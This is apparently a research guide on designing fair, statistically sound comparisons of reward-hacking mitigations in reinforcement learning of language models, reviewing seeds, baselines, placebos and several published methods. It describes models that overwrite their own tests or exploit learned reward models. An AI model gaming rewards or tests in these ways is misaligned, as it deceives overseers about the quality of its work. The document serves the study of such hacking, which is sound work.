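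The usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small test sets because it relies on the central limit theorem, which holds for large samples. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 questions, it contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It fails completely when a model never hacks in the test, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling zeros gives only zeros. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or simple Bayesian intervals instead. For zero hacks in 100 answers, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

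If a language model decides which answers are hacks, its errors add to the uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions made standard errors 53% to 70% too small. The problem grows with the number of answers, because the interval narrows around a value that still depends on one judge. Grading part of the test with a second judge and different instructions would show how much these choices affect the result.

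### New seeds for the final comparison

The runs used to choose settings shouldn't count in the final comparison. Suppose researchers try ten settings with three seeds each, and half of all runs hack at every setting. The chance that at least one setting shows no hacking in its three runs is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{10} \approx 74\%$$

If they choose that setting and report the same three runs, they will claim to have eliminated hacking, even though about half of the runs with new seeds would hack.

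Selection by proxy reward can cause the opposite error, because it favors settings whose seeds happened to find an exploit. Reusing those runs as the reported results would make the baseline look worse than it is. Both methods therefore need new seeds after the settings are final, and the report should include every run that was started.

Giving every method the same fixed list of seeds doesn't ensure a fair comparison. Agarwal and colleagues point out that particular seeds may favor particular algorithms, and that the goal is to learn how a method performs on untried seeds.

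### Many methods and metrics

A 5% threshold allows, on average, one false positive in 20 tests when there is no real effect. If a paper compares five useless mitigations with a baseline on four independent metrics, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. With five mitigations and one metric, each p-value has to be below 0.01. If each method has ten runs and none hack under the mitigation, seven baseline runs must hack for the difference to be significant, instead of five without the correction. Holm's method controls the same overall error rate but is less strict. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. If three tests give p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040,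 only the first is significant under Bonferroni, but all three are under Holm.

For studies with many related tests, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. This suits an early screen of many mitigations when the team will retest the promising ones. Software such as *evalci* (2026) combines these corrections with paired and clustered analysis.

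Choosing one main comparison in advance reduces the number of tests. A claim that requires all of several results to hold needs no correction for multiple comparisons across them. For example, if a mitigation counts as successful only when it reduces hacking and also preserves correctness, a false claim of success has to pass both tests, which is harder than passing one.

*Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that selecting which seeds to report is a form of multiple comparison. Reporting the best three runs out of ten means choosing among 120 possible sets, and readers can't correct the published p-value for that choice if they don't know about the other seven runs.

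### No significant difference is not equivalence

If four of ten baseline runs hack and none of ten mitigated runs do, the p-value is 0.087. The experiment is too small to tell whether the mitigation works, so the result shouldn't be taken as evidence that it doesn't. Misreading a nonsignificant result is at least as common with claims about side effects, when researchers report no significant loss of performance and readers take this to mean there was no loss.

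To show that two methods perform equally well, researchers first have to decide how large a difference would matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets bounds for this difference in advance. In the standard equivalence test at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within the bounds.

Suppose a loss or gain of up to 3 points is acceptable. The baseline solves 60% of problems on average and the mitigated model 59.5%, and the standard deviation between runs is 3 points for both. With five runs per method, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −4.0 to +3.0 points. The difference isn't significant, but a loss of 4 points is still plausible, so the methods aren't shown to be equivalent. With 20 runs per method and the same averages and standard deviations, the interval runs from −2.1 to +1.1 points.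 This is within the 3-point limit, so the claim of equivalence is justified.

Showing that hacking is rare takes even more runs. If two mitigations each have no hacking in ten runs, one could have a true rate of 1% and the other 20%. To establish with 95% confidence that hacking will occur in fewer than 5% of training runs, a team would need 59 runs with no hacking.

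## Designing and reporting a complete comparison

No single baseline can rule out every rival explanation for a mitigation's success. A complete study compares the mitigation with seven alternatives, and only some of them need extra training:

| Comparison | Question it answers | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Did training cause the hacking? | None |
| Training without the exploit | How well does the model do when it can't hack? | Yes |
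| Training with the exploit and no mitigation | Does this environment produce hacking? | Yes |
| Tuned KL penalty | Would a standard restraint work as well? | Yes |
| Early stopping | Does the mitigation only delay hacking? | None, if the team saves checkpoints |
| Lower learning rate | Does the mitigation only slow learning? | None beyond the baseline's own sweep |
| Placebo | Does the mitigation's information matter, or only its machinery? | Yes |

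*Steering RL Training* shows how the simplest of these controls work in a coding environment where the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B can overwrite its own tests. The starting model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers, so the frequent hacking after training must have come from training. The study also trained models with and without the exploit, but it lists no runs with early stopping, a lower learning rate or a placebo.

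Testing the starting model can also show that training did not create the errors, in which case a mitigation can't prevent training from teaching them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined wrong programs that passed a weak set of tests. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the same wrong output was at least as common among such programs from the untrained models as among those from the trained models.

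The run without the exploit should otherwise match the unmitigated run. In the overwriting environment, researchers can close the loophole without changing the tests. Zhang instead replaced the original tests, about 3 per task, with about 105 generated ones. The two sets shared no tests on 313 of 378 tasks, so the runs differed in more than how easily a wrong program could pass.

### Placebo runs

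A placebo run keeps the mitigation's procedure but removes the information it provides. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, regardless of its content. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward depended on correctness. Without a placebo run, a new reward that raised this model's accuracy by 20 points would look like a success, even though random rewards raised it by more.

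Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing explanations for the difference and considers the question open:

- GRPO clips its updates, which limits how far each one can change an answer's probability. This may amplify behavior that is already common. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's habit of reasoning in Python code rose from 65% of answers to over 90%.
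- Qwen may have seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.
- Stronger models may simply suffer less damage from random rewards.

A placebo run has to start from the same checkpoint as the mitigated run, because the starting checkpoint can change the outcome even within one model family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the same OLMo model on identical answers with identical random rewards, and the outcomes differed.

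Random rewards could also reduce hacking. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues constructed a problem with two equally good actions and found that GRPO drifted toward whichever was more likely at the start. A hack that starts out rare could become rarer in the same way. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how varied it is. If the output becomes less varied, the model may never find an unusual exploit.

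The right placebo depends on the mitigation. Suppose a monitor flags suspected hacks and each flagged answer loses 1 point of reward. The placebo could shuffle the flags among the answers in a batch, so that the number of penalties stays the same but they have no connection to hacking. These penalties still affect training, because GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation. If a share $p$ of the answers earn a reward of 1 and random penalties hit a share $f$, the reward variance rises from $p(1-p)$ to $p(1-p)+f(1-f)$. The scaled difference between passing and failing answers then shrinks by the factor

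$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p)+f(1-f)}}$$

When $p$ and $f$ are both one half, the factor is 0.71. The useful part of each update is about 30% smaller and the rest is noise, so the model learns more slowly even though the penalties carry no information about hacking.

Other mitigations need different placebos. If the method discards flagged answers, the placebo should discard the same number at random, because a smaller batch can change the result. If the method adds an instruction to the prompt, the placebo should add an irrelevant one of similar length. Shao and colleagues found that an irrelevant prompt could sometimes give Qwen2.5-Math-7B high accuracy before any training. For Deng and colleagues' method, which restricts gradients to directions taken from clean training, the placebo would use the same number of random directions. Random directions preserve much less of the gradient, so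 anyone running this comparison would also have to rescale the placebo's updates to match the length of the method's.

### Why baselines need re-running

The random-reward result also shows how much a measured gain depends on the baseline's score. Shao and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy at 49.4%, while Chandak and colleagues used 64.3%, from Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardized evaluation. Against the higher baseline, random rewards raised accuracy by only 6.5 points and correct rewards by 14.2.

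However, this correction compares scores from two different setups. In a discussion of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, the LessWrong version of the analysis, one reader objected that a better setup might raise the trained model's score by just as much. Chandak and colleagues agreed that using one setup for all models would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models weren't publicly available. The reader concluded that the papers provide insufficient evidence for their claims, which is weaker than saying the claims are false.

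*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) partly supports both sides. It found that the official chat template, which formats a question as a conversation, greatly lowers the accuracy of the Qwen base models, so their starting scores were probably too low. But in its replication, random rewards still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though they had only a marginal effect on the instruction-tuned version.

A copied baseline score can be too low or too high for the comparison. Researchers should therefore run every baseline themselves with the same prompts, sampling settings, length limit and answer checking as the new method.

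Evaluation code can favor one model even when it is identical for both. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested answer extractors, the programs that find a model's final answer in its text, on four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain from training was 22.5 points when measured with extractors copied from public code. On the same outputs, it was only 4.0 points with an extractor that also recognized answers stated in ordinary text. The base models had usually stated their answers in a sentence, while the trained models more often put them in a marked box, which most of the public extractors check first.

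Overall, 82% of the reported gain came from the format, or 77% when independent language models read the answers instead. But for a 32-billion-parameter pair, almost none of the gain came from the format.

Lyu could make this check without training anything because the outputs were saved. Studies of reward hacking should also save their outputs, because a detector written for one form of an exploit may miss another form that the mitigated model has learned. A second detector can find that other form only if the outputs still exist.

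### Matching compute, data and reward-model size

Some mitigations introduce a new idea but also use more resources. For example, an ensemble uses $k$ reward models and may lower the reward when they disagree. If the baseline is a single reward model the same size as each one in the ensemble, the ensemble has $k$ times as many parameters and needs $k$ times as much compute to train and to score answers.

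A common rule of thumb for the computation per token is 2 operations per parameter when a network reads or writes text and 6 when it also learns from the text. If the language model has $N$ parameters and each reward model has $N_r$, then writing, learning from and scoring one token takes about

$$2N + 6N + 2kN_r$$

operations. When the reward models are as large as the language model, this comes to $10N$ for a single reward model and $18N$ for an ensemble of five. The ensemble run uses 80% more compute, not counting the training of the reward models. For the cost of eight ensemble trials, the baseline could have 14.

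A single reward model with $k$ times as many parameters as each ensemble member is an important comparison. It takes about the same compute as the ensemble to train on the same examples and to score answers. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models are less prone to overoptimization, so size alone might explain an ensemble's advantage. The placebo for the ensemble would keep all $k$ models but shuffle the disagreement penalties among answers.

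The ensemble and the single-model baseline should also train on the same data. If five reward models each learn from a different 20,000 comparisons, the single model should get all 100,000. Under Aouad and colleagues' scaling law, five times as much data would raise the peak gold score by about 8% without any ensemble.

Comparing the ensemble with one small reward model is still useful to a developer who already has that model and wants to know whether adding four more is worthwhile. But it can't show that combining models works better than using the same resources on one.

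### What checklists ask for

Conferences and journals use checklists to make authors report such details. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, rejects papers that leave out its checklist. The checklist asks whether a paper:

- gives the hyperparameters and explains how the authors chose them;
- reports suitable error bars, and says which sources of variation they capture and how the authors calculated them;
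- gives the compute for each run and in total, and discloses whether the project used more on preliminary or failed experiments.

These questions don't specifically cover each method's search range or number of trials. Authors could answer "yes" to all of them after tuning their own method much harder than the baseline, although an honest account of how they chose the settings should reveal this. They can also answer "no" if they give a reason, for example that error bars would take too much compute, and this is generally not grounds for rejection.

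The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language-processing conference, is more specific about tuning. Authors are asked to report the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the bounds of each hyperparameter, the best settings, and the method and criterion for choosing them. If they reported these details separately for each method, readers could see whether the search was unequal.

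*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning. It has 32 items in eight modules, including one on modeling decisions and one on metrics and uncertainty. It excludes research on machine learning methods, a category that would include most papers that propose a mitigation for reward hacking, though Kapoor and colleagues say parts of it could help there too.

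Asking researchers more questions about their statistics doesn't necessarily improve their research. In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) criticizes how much the NeurIPS questions on statistics have grown since 2021, when there was only one line about error bars. Recht considers that line reasonable because it is useful to know whether a result is stable, and cites reinforcement learning in a robotics simulator as an example where results vary wildly. Results in reward hacking experiments often vary just as much, so there is a strong case for repeating runs even if the longer list is excessive.

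Evidence on compliance is mostly indirect. The audits by Card and colleagues and by Mukhtar and colleagues found that papers often leave out such details, but neither audit covered the current NeurIPS questions. A completed checklist shows only that the authors answered the questions, because NeurIPS accepts a justified "no."

### A preregistered comparison

Researchers fill in checklists after the experiment, when they already know which choices favor their method. With preregistration, they instead write down the hypotheses, analysis and success criteria before seeing the data. Zhang preregistered a comparison of two sets of tests used as rewards for coding.

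Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 Python tasks for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests, which accept some wrong programs, and five used a larger, generated set of tests. The plan fixed the tasks, the number of seeds and steps, and a margin of 1.5 percentage points. Zhang would count the average harm as acceptable if training on the original tests reduced accuracy on held-out tasks by less than this margin. Measured accuracy fell by 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 on the drop, so the result met the criterion.

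The paper also reports the parts of the plan that failed. Zhang had planned to check by hand whether the rewarded programs in a sample were really wrong. The first check failed because 8 of 24 verdicts depended on flaws in the tests, and a replacement failed because new evidence overturned 6 of 20. Zhang then audited all 2,821 programs from the main experiment that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. As the audit rules improved, the share judged really wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. Readers who saw only the last number would not know how much it depended on the rules.

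Zhang labels every main result as planned or found afterward. In one unplanned result, training on the weak tests lowered scores by 1.6 points on the held-out tasks whose own tests were weak. Zhang repeated this analysis in 106 reasonable ways and, after correcting for the search, got p-values from 0.09 to 0.39. The effect was the opposite in a second model. Without the labels, the paper could easily have presented this finding as its headline result.

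Preregistration doesn't make a comparison fair by itself. Zhang used the same hyperparameters for both sets of tests instead of tuning each separately. Li and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models inherit hacks from their starting point, but their own toy experiment shows that a different learning rate can turn suppression into amplification. Zhang's bound therefore applies to the hyperparameters used in that study, small models and 400 steps. A preregistered mitigation study should also fix the search ranges, the number of trials, the selection signal and the treatment of collapsed runs.

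A fair comparison may find that the mitigation has no advantage. NeurIPS has a category for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result, though it expects the bar to be high.

### What a complete design costs

Suppose a team compares four methods: training without a mitigation, a tuned KL penalty, the mitigation and its placebo. It tries eight settings for each, then trains each winner with ten new seeds. This takes

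$$4 \times 8 + 4 \times 10 = 72 \text{ runs}$$

The unmitigated method's eight settings can all be learning rates, so they include the comparison with a lower rate. Each of the other methods can combine four learning rates with two values of its own strength setting. Early stopping requires only the saved checkpoints from the unmitigated runs, and the starting model requires only testing.

*Steering RL Training* reports a cost of about 60 dollars per run, so 72 runs would cost about 4,300 dollars. Five more runs without the exploit, using the winning unmitigated settings, would add 300 dollars. The estimate is somewhat high because the 60 dollars is for runs that also store the model's internal activations for a monitor. Those runs took about 3.5 hours on five GPUs. Ordinary runs took 3 hours on four GPUs, which would cost about 41 dollars at the same price per GPU-hour. If only the mitigation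 and its placebo need the monitor, the 72 runs would cost about 3,600 dollars.

Failed runs and fees for outside models add to the cost. Wong, who ran the study, reported spending $7,025 on processors and $884 on a language model that judged answers. At $60 per run, the processor budget would have paid for 117 runs. Wong used it to compare many mitigations with three seeds each, which is a reasonable way to find promising ones. A complete test of one mitigation would have cost less than that budget.

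If money is short, the team should first drop extra mitigations and environments. The next savings come from the 72 runs themselves, and each one limits what the team can claim:

| Cut from the full design | Runs saved | Dollars saved | What the team can no longer claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the placebo the mitigation's settings instead of tuning it | 8 | 480 | That the mitigation beats a well-tuned placebo |
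| Train five final seeds per method instead of ten | 20 | 1,200 | That hacking is rare under the mitigation |
| Leave out the KL penalty | 18 | 1,080 | That the mitigation beats standard practice |
| Leave out the placebo | 18 | 1,080 | That the mitigation works for the stated reason |

Tuning the placebo is the best thing to cut first, because running the placebo at the mitigation's settings still tests whether the information matters at those settings. Whether to cut seeds next depends on how often unmitigated runs hack in the environment. If all five unmitigated runs hack and none of the five mitigated runs do, Fisher's test gives $p = 0.008$, though the true hacking rate under the mitigation could still be as high as 45%. If only about half of unmitigated runs hack, a comparison with five seeds per arm will usually fail to detect even a perfect mitigation. In that case, the team should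 keep ten seeds and leave out the KL penalty or the placebo.

The unmitigated baseline's learning rate sweep should be the last thing the team cuts. Without it, the team can't tell whether a method reduces hacking or just learns more slowly. In the smallest design worth running, the team tries four settings for each of two methods, then runs each method's best setting with five new seeds. This takes 18 runs and costs about $1,080. It can support the claim that the mitigation greatly reduced one kind of hacking in one model and one environment, compared with a lightly tuned baseline. With a single seed per method, the team can only compare two finished models, not the methods used to train them.

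## The evidence on learned reward models

Researchers have tried to stop language models from exploiting learned reward models by combining several reward models, reshaping the reward, penalizing unfamiliar answers, or changing how the optimizer computes its updates. Nearly all of these methods beat a baseline in their first published test, but the baselines differ greatly in quality.

### Ensembles of reward models

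Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first study of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models. They trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds, then combined their scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ in one of three ways. Mean optimization uses the average score $\bar R$, and worst-case optimization uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses

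$$\bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2$$

so an answer loses reward when the models disagree about it. The hope is that a flaw in one reward model will be missing from the others.

The setup followed Gao and colleagues' synthetic design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a language model of 1.4 billion and proxies of 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. In many experiments the team flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-$n$ sampling and noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single 44-million-parameter reward model. With noisy labels, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble won 58.2% of comparisons against single reward models of that size under best-of-$n$ sampling and 63.0% under PPO. With clean labels, it won 57.2% and 60.2%.

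Ensembles alone did not fully prevent overoptimization under PPO, but ensembles with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01 did, with no visible loss in performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered its final gold score. The team then extended some runs with noisy labels and the small penalty from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, and the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best. If the ensembles had only slowed learning, their scores would probably have declined by then. Their scores also leveled off higher than those from a strong KL penalty alone, so this is good evidence that the method works without a stopping rule, at least in a synthetic setup.

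Coste and colleagues tuned the methods fairly evenly, choosing each method's KL coefficient by its final gold score. This is oracle selection, but every method benefited from it. The two conservative ensembles matched or beat single reward models at every coefficient. The paper lists one PPO learning rate, $10^{-6}$, and reports no sweep.

The main PPO comparison used three seeds, and most other comparisons used one. But all these runs shared the same five reward models, so each comparison tests only one ensemble. Individual reward models behaved quite differently, so another set of five might give a larger or smaller gain. Under best-of-$n$ sampling, for example, the model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

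The ensemble also had five times as many parameters as each single model. Coste and colleagues argue that a larger reward model requires expensive pretraining, while an ensemble only requires fine-tuning several copies of an existing model. That is a good practical reason to use an ensemble, but it doesn't show that five small models outperform one large model. Their results nearly allow this comparison, since five of the smallest models have 35 million parameters in total and the middle-sized model has 44 million.

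*Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. If every member has learned the same error, their scores agree, and the ensemble doesn't stop the language model from exploiting the error. Ensembles did better when their members came from different pretraining runs. The members in Coste and colleagues' study shared their pretraining and differed only in the scoring layer's initial values and the order of the data, so they were especially likely to share errors. On the other hand, randomly flipped labels are probably easier for an ensemble to handle than a bias that all human raters share.

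### A stopping signal inside the reward model

InfoRM, the reward model in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, is designed to avoid learning irrelevant features. It passes each answer through an information bottleneck, a compact internal representation trained to keep only what helps predict preferences. Answers that exploit the reward tend to lie far from the starting model's answers in this representation. Developers can therefore use a growing share of such outliers to decide when to stop optimizing against the reward model, without measuring the true reward.

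In the result described earlier, a model stopped by this signal beat one trained with a KL penalty. The two runs differed in both restraint and stopping time. The fairest test would also apply the stopping signal to the KL-penalized run.

### Reward shaping

Preference as Reward (PAR), the method in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, transforms the reward model's score without changing the model itself. For each prompt, it compares the score $r$ of the new answer with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of an answer from the starting model. The training reward is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This reward rises quickly with $r$ when the two scores are close and levels off toward 1 as $r$ moves further above $r_{\text{ref}}$, so raising an already high score adds almost nothing to the reward.

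The main comparison used AlpacaEval 2 to test the final Gemma 2 2B models after PPO training for one pass through the data. PAR's length-corrected win rate against the starting model was 70.8%. The next best method, which rescales the reward by its running minimum and maximum, had 67.0%, and PPO with the unshaped reward had 0.1%. A win rate that low means the unshaped model had broken down, so almost any method that restrained training would have looked good in comparison.

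Part of the breakdown may come from the low KL penalty coefficient, which was 0.005 in this comparison. In a separate experiment, raising the coefficient for unshaped PPO from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. The main baseline used one-twentieth of that higher value.

PAR also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. If an answer's score is $x$ points above the reference, a small further increase in the score raises PAR's reward by only $\sigma'(x) = \sigma(x)\,(1-\sigma(x))$ times as much. For small changes, PAR with coefficient $\beta$ therefore makes the same trade-off as the unshaped reward with coefficient

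$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(x) = \frac{\beta}{\sigma(x)\,\big(1-\sigma(x)\big)}$$

With $\beta = 0.005$, this is 0.02 at $x=0$, 0.05 at $x=2$ and 0.11 at $x=3$. Once answers score 3 points above the reference, PAR restrains the model about as much as the stronger penalty that improved the baseline.

PAR could still be better than any fixed penalty, because it limits optimization more strongly as scores enter the range where the reward model is least reliable. The team found that the reward model's preferences stopped tracking the judge's verdicts once those preferences exceeded about 80%. Running unshaped PPO with several penalty coefficients between 0.02 and 0.1 would show how much of PAR's lead a fixed penalty cannot match.

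Some of the other baselines also look badly tuned for this setting. ODIN, which is meant to prevent needlessly long answers, produced the longest answers of any method, about four times as long as the starting model's, and won no comparisons.

A second set of experiments compared PAR only with the unshaped reward and DPO, on four base models. Under PPO, PAR remained stable, but training with the unshaped reward broke down on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In both failures, the proxy reward eventually collapsed along with the win rate. This final collapse is training instability, not reward hacking, and a lower learning rate might have prevented it. The team tuned the learning rate for each base model and algorithm but lists only one rate for both rewards, and a rate that suits a reward between 0 and 1 may be too high for an unbounded one.

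PAR made little difference on Qwen3-4B under PPO. Under GRPO, the unshaped reward did slightly better than PAR on that model, with a win rate of about 84% against 81%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the final win rates were about 52% for GRPO with the unshaped reward, 62% for GRPO with PAR and 74% for DPO, which doesn't use a reward model during training.

The team acknowledges that PAR has a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that a developer can safely stop training over a longer period. During a second pass of training, PAR's win rate held up while those of its two closest rivals declined. This is useful, but the paper doesn't report how many seeds its PPO comparisons used. Two of its authors also judged 200 pairs of answers and gave PAR's models win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. They judged no answers from the unshaped baseline,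 so their ratings support the automatic judge's reliability but not the comparison with that baseline.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A reward model is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* therefore introduces BSPO, which trains the reward model to predict the text of its training answers as well as to score them. A token counts as unsupported if this predictor gives it a probability of less than one in 10,000. When the language model picks an unsupported token, the critic, a network that estimates future reward for PPO, assigns the answer a very low value. This penalizes unfamiliar tokens without directly changing the reward of familiar ones.

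The team tested the premise in three ordinary PPO runs. The proxy matched the gold model on 72% to 76% of answer pairs with only supported tokens, but on just 58% to 62% of pairs with unsupported tokens. In the main synthetic experiments, BSPO's gold score kept rising for three sizes of reward model, while most baselines overoptimized.

The most informative test used GPT-4o as the judge instead of a gold model. The final BSPO model won 61.5% of comparisons with the starting model. Against the same model, ordinary PPO won 50.8% after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158. BSPO also beat the 79-step PPO model in 60.5% of comparisons, so PPO would still have done worse than BSPO if stopped at the better of its two checkpoints. However, PPO might have peaked at an untested step, and this experiment had no run with a tuned KL penalty.

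The synthetic experiments included a KL baseline, but the paper's hyperparameter tables omit its coefficient, though a separate plot covers several coefficients. BSPO avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences from the starting model, while the penalized runs failed at smaller ones, so BSPO seems to do more than keep the model close to its starting point. The paper reports neither a learning-rate sweep nor the number of seeds behind the main curves, so luck and weak tuning of the baselines could explain part of the gain.

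In these experiments, Coste and colleagues' conservative ensembles still overoptimized. The two studies may not conflict. In the original study, ensembles also overoptimized under PPO until the team added a small KL penalty, and the BSPO paper's description of its ensemble baselines doesn't include one. BSPO also trained at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, ten times the rate in the ensemble study. If the ensemble baselines used the same rate, the larger steps could have taken their policies much further into the range where every ensemble member is wrong.

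### Discounting fragile updates

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on the direction of each update. In GRPO-style training, an answer's advantage $A_j$ is its reward minus the average reward of the sampled answers to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If a slight change to the reward model would flip the sign, the update is unreliable. Their method, SignCert-PO, computes the worst case over small changes to the reward model's final layer, which replaces the advantage with

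$$\tilde A_j = A_j - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(A_j)\,\big\lVert h_j-\bar h\big\rVert$$

Here $h_j$ is the list of features that the reward model extracts from answer $j$, $\bar h$ is the average over the group, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the allowed change. If an answer has an advantage of 0.5, a correction of 0.2 reduces it to 0.3. A correction of 0.7 reduces it to −0.2, so training makes the answer less likely instead of more likely.

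SignCert-PO needs only one reward model and no access to that model's training data. On Reddit summaries and general instructions, it had a higher gold-model win rate than all four baselines in most settings. The baselines were an unmodified GRPO variant, an uncertainty-weighted ensemble, BSPO, and AdvPO, which also penalizes uncertain rewards.

The correction shrinks every advantage that it doesn't reverse, so it might reduce reward hacking by slowing learning. Adam would cancel a uniform reduction, but this one is larger for unusual answers. A good control would shuffle the corrections among the answers in a batch. The updates would shrink by similar amounts, but the corrections would no longer depend on which answers are fragile.

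### How gradient regularization works

Of these methods, gradient regularization has the most detailed tuning record. Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that hacks often occur at sharp peaks of the proxy reward. If a small change in wording makes an answer's score jump while its real quality barely changes, the reward model is wrong about at least one of the two versions.

They prove a bound on the resulting error. Assume that two answers within distance $\delta$ of each other differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. Let $P$ be the probability that two sampled answers are this close but differ in proxy reward by more than $K$, where $K > L\delta$. The reward model's loss on preference pairs then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

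$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

Avoiding sharp peaks reduces $P$, which lowers this minimum error. The full argument assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which language models don't have, so it motivates the method without guaranteeing its results.

To steer training away from sharp peaks, the method adds a penalty on the size of the gradient. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss, which is the negative of the average proxy reward. The method minimizes $\mathcal{L} + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact gradient of the second term requires second derivatives, so the software estimates it from two ordinary gradients:

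$$g_1 = \nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi), \qquad g_2 = \nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi+\varepsilon g_1), \qquad g = g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2-g_1)$$

The point $\phi + \varepsilon g_1$ is a slightly worse model, reached by a small step in the direction that lowers the proxy reward. If the gradient changes a lot over that step, the reward surface is sharply curved and the correction is large. The team used $\varepsilon = 0.001$ throughout. In the mathematics experiments $\gamma$ was also 0.001, so apart from gradient clipping the update is $g_2$, the gradient at the slightly worse model.

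Both gradients use the same sampled answers, so the method adds little time. In one setup, generating answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and the update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06.

### Win rates on AlpacaFarm

The main experiment trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. It compared gradient regularization with no restraint, a KL penalty, and a KL penalty with periodic resets of its reference model. The win rates are against reference answers, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge:

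| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No restraint | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | **18.5%** | **29.2%** | **59.2%** |

Gradient regularization beats the KL penalty by 6.4 points for the largest model but by only 1.6 for each of the other models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team ran the whole pipeline three times, including supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and a new hyperparameter search each time. The repeats therefore cover the reward model's seed and the search as well as the training run, which is rare.

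| Method | Pipeline 1 | Pipeline 2 | Pipeline 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% | 30.4% |
| KL penalty with resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| Gradient regularization | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |

The 1.5-billion column in the first table matches pipeline 2, not the mean. Results differ far more between pipelines than between methods, so methods should be compared within each pipeline. Gradient regularization beats the KL penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points in the three pipelines. The mean lead is 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.4 and a p-value of 0.053 in a paired t-test. A small real advantage is likely, but three pipelines are not quite enough to establish it. Gradient regularization's lead over resets is 6.0, 2.1 and −2.2 points, which is compatible with no difference.

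The most impressive number in the paper, the 3-billion-parameter result, comes from a single pipeline. Its lead is twice the largest of the three leads at 1.5 billion. The method may help larger models more, or it may have helped with this reward model in particular, which learned from half as many comparisons as the smaller ones. A repeat at this size would be more valuable than any other additional experiment.

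### Testing the comparison

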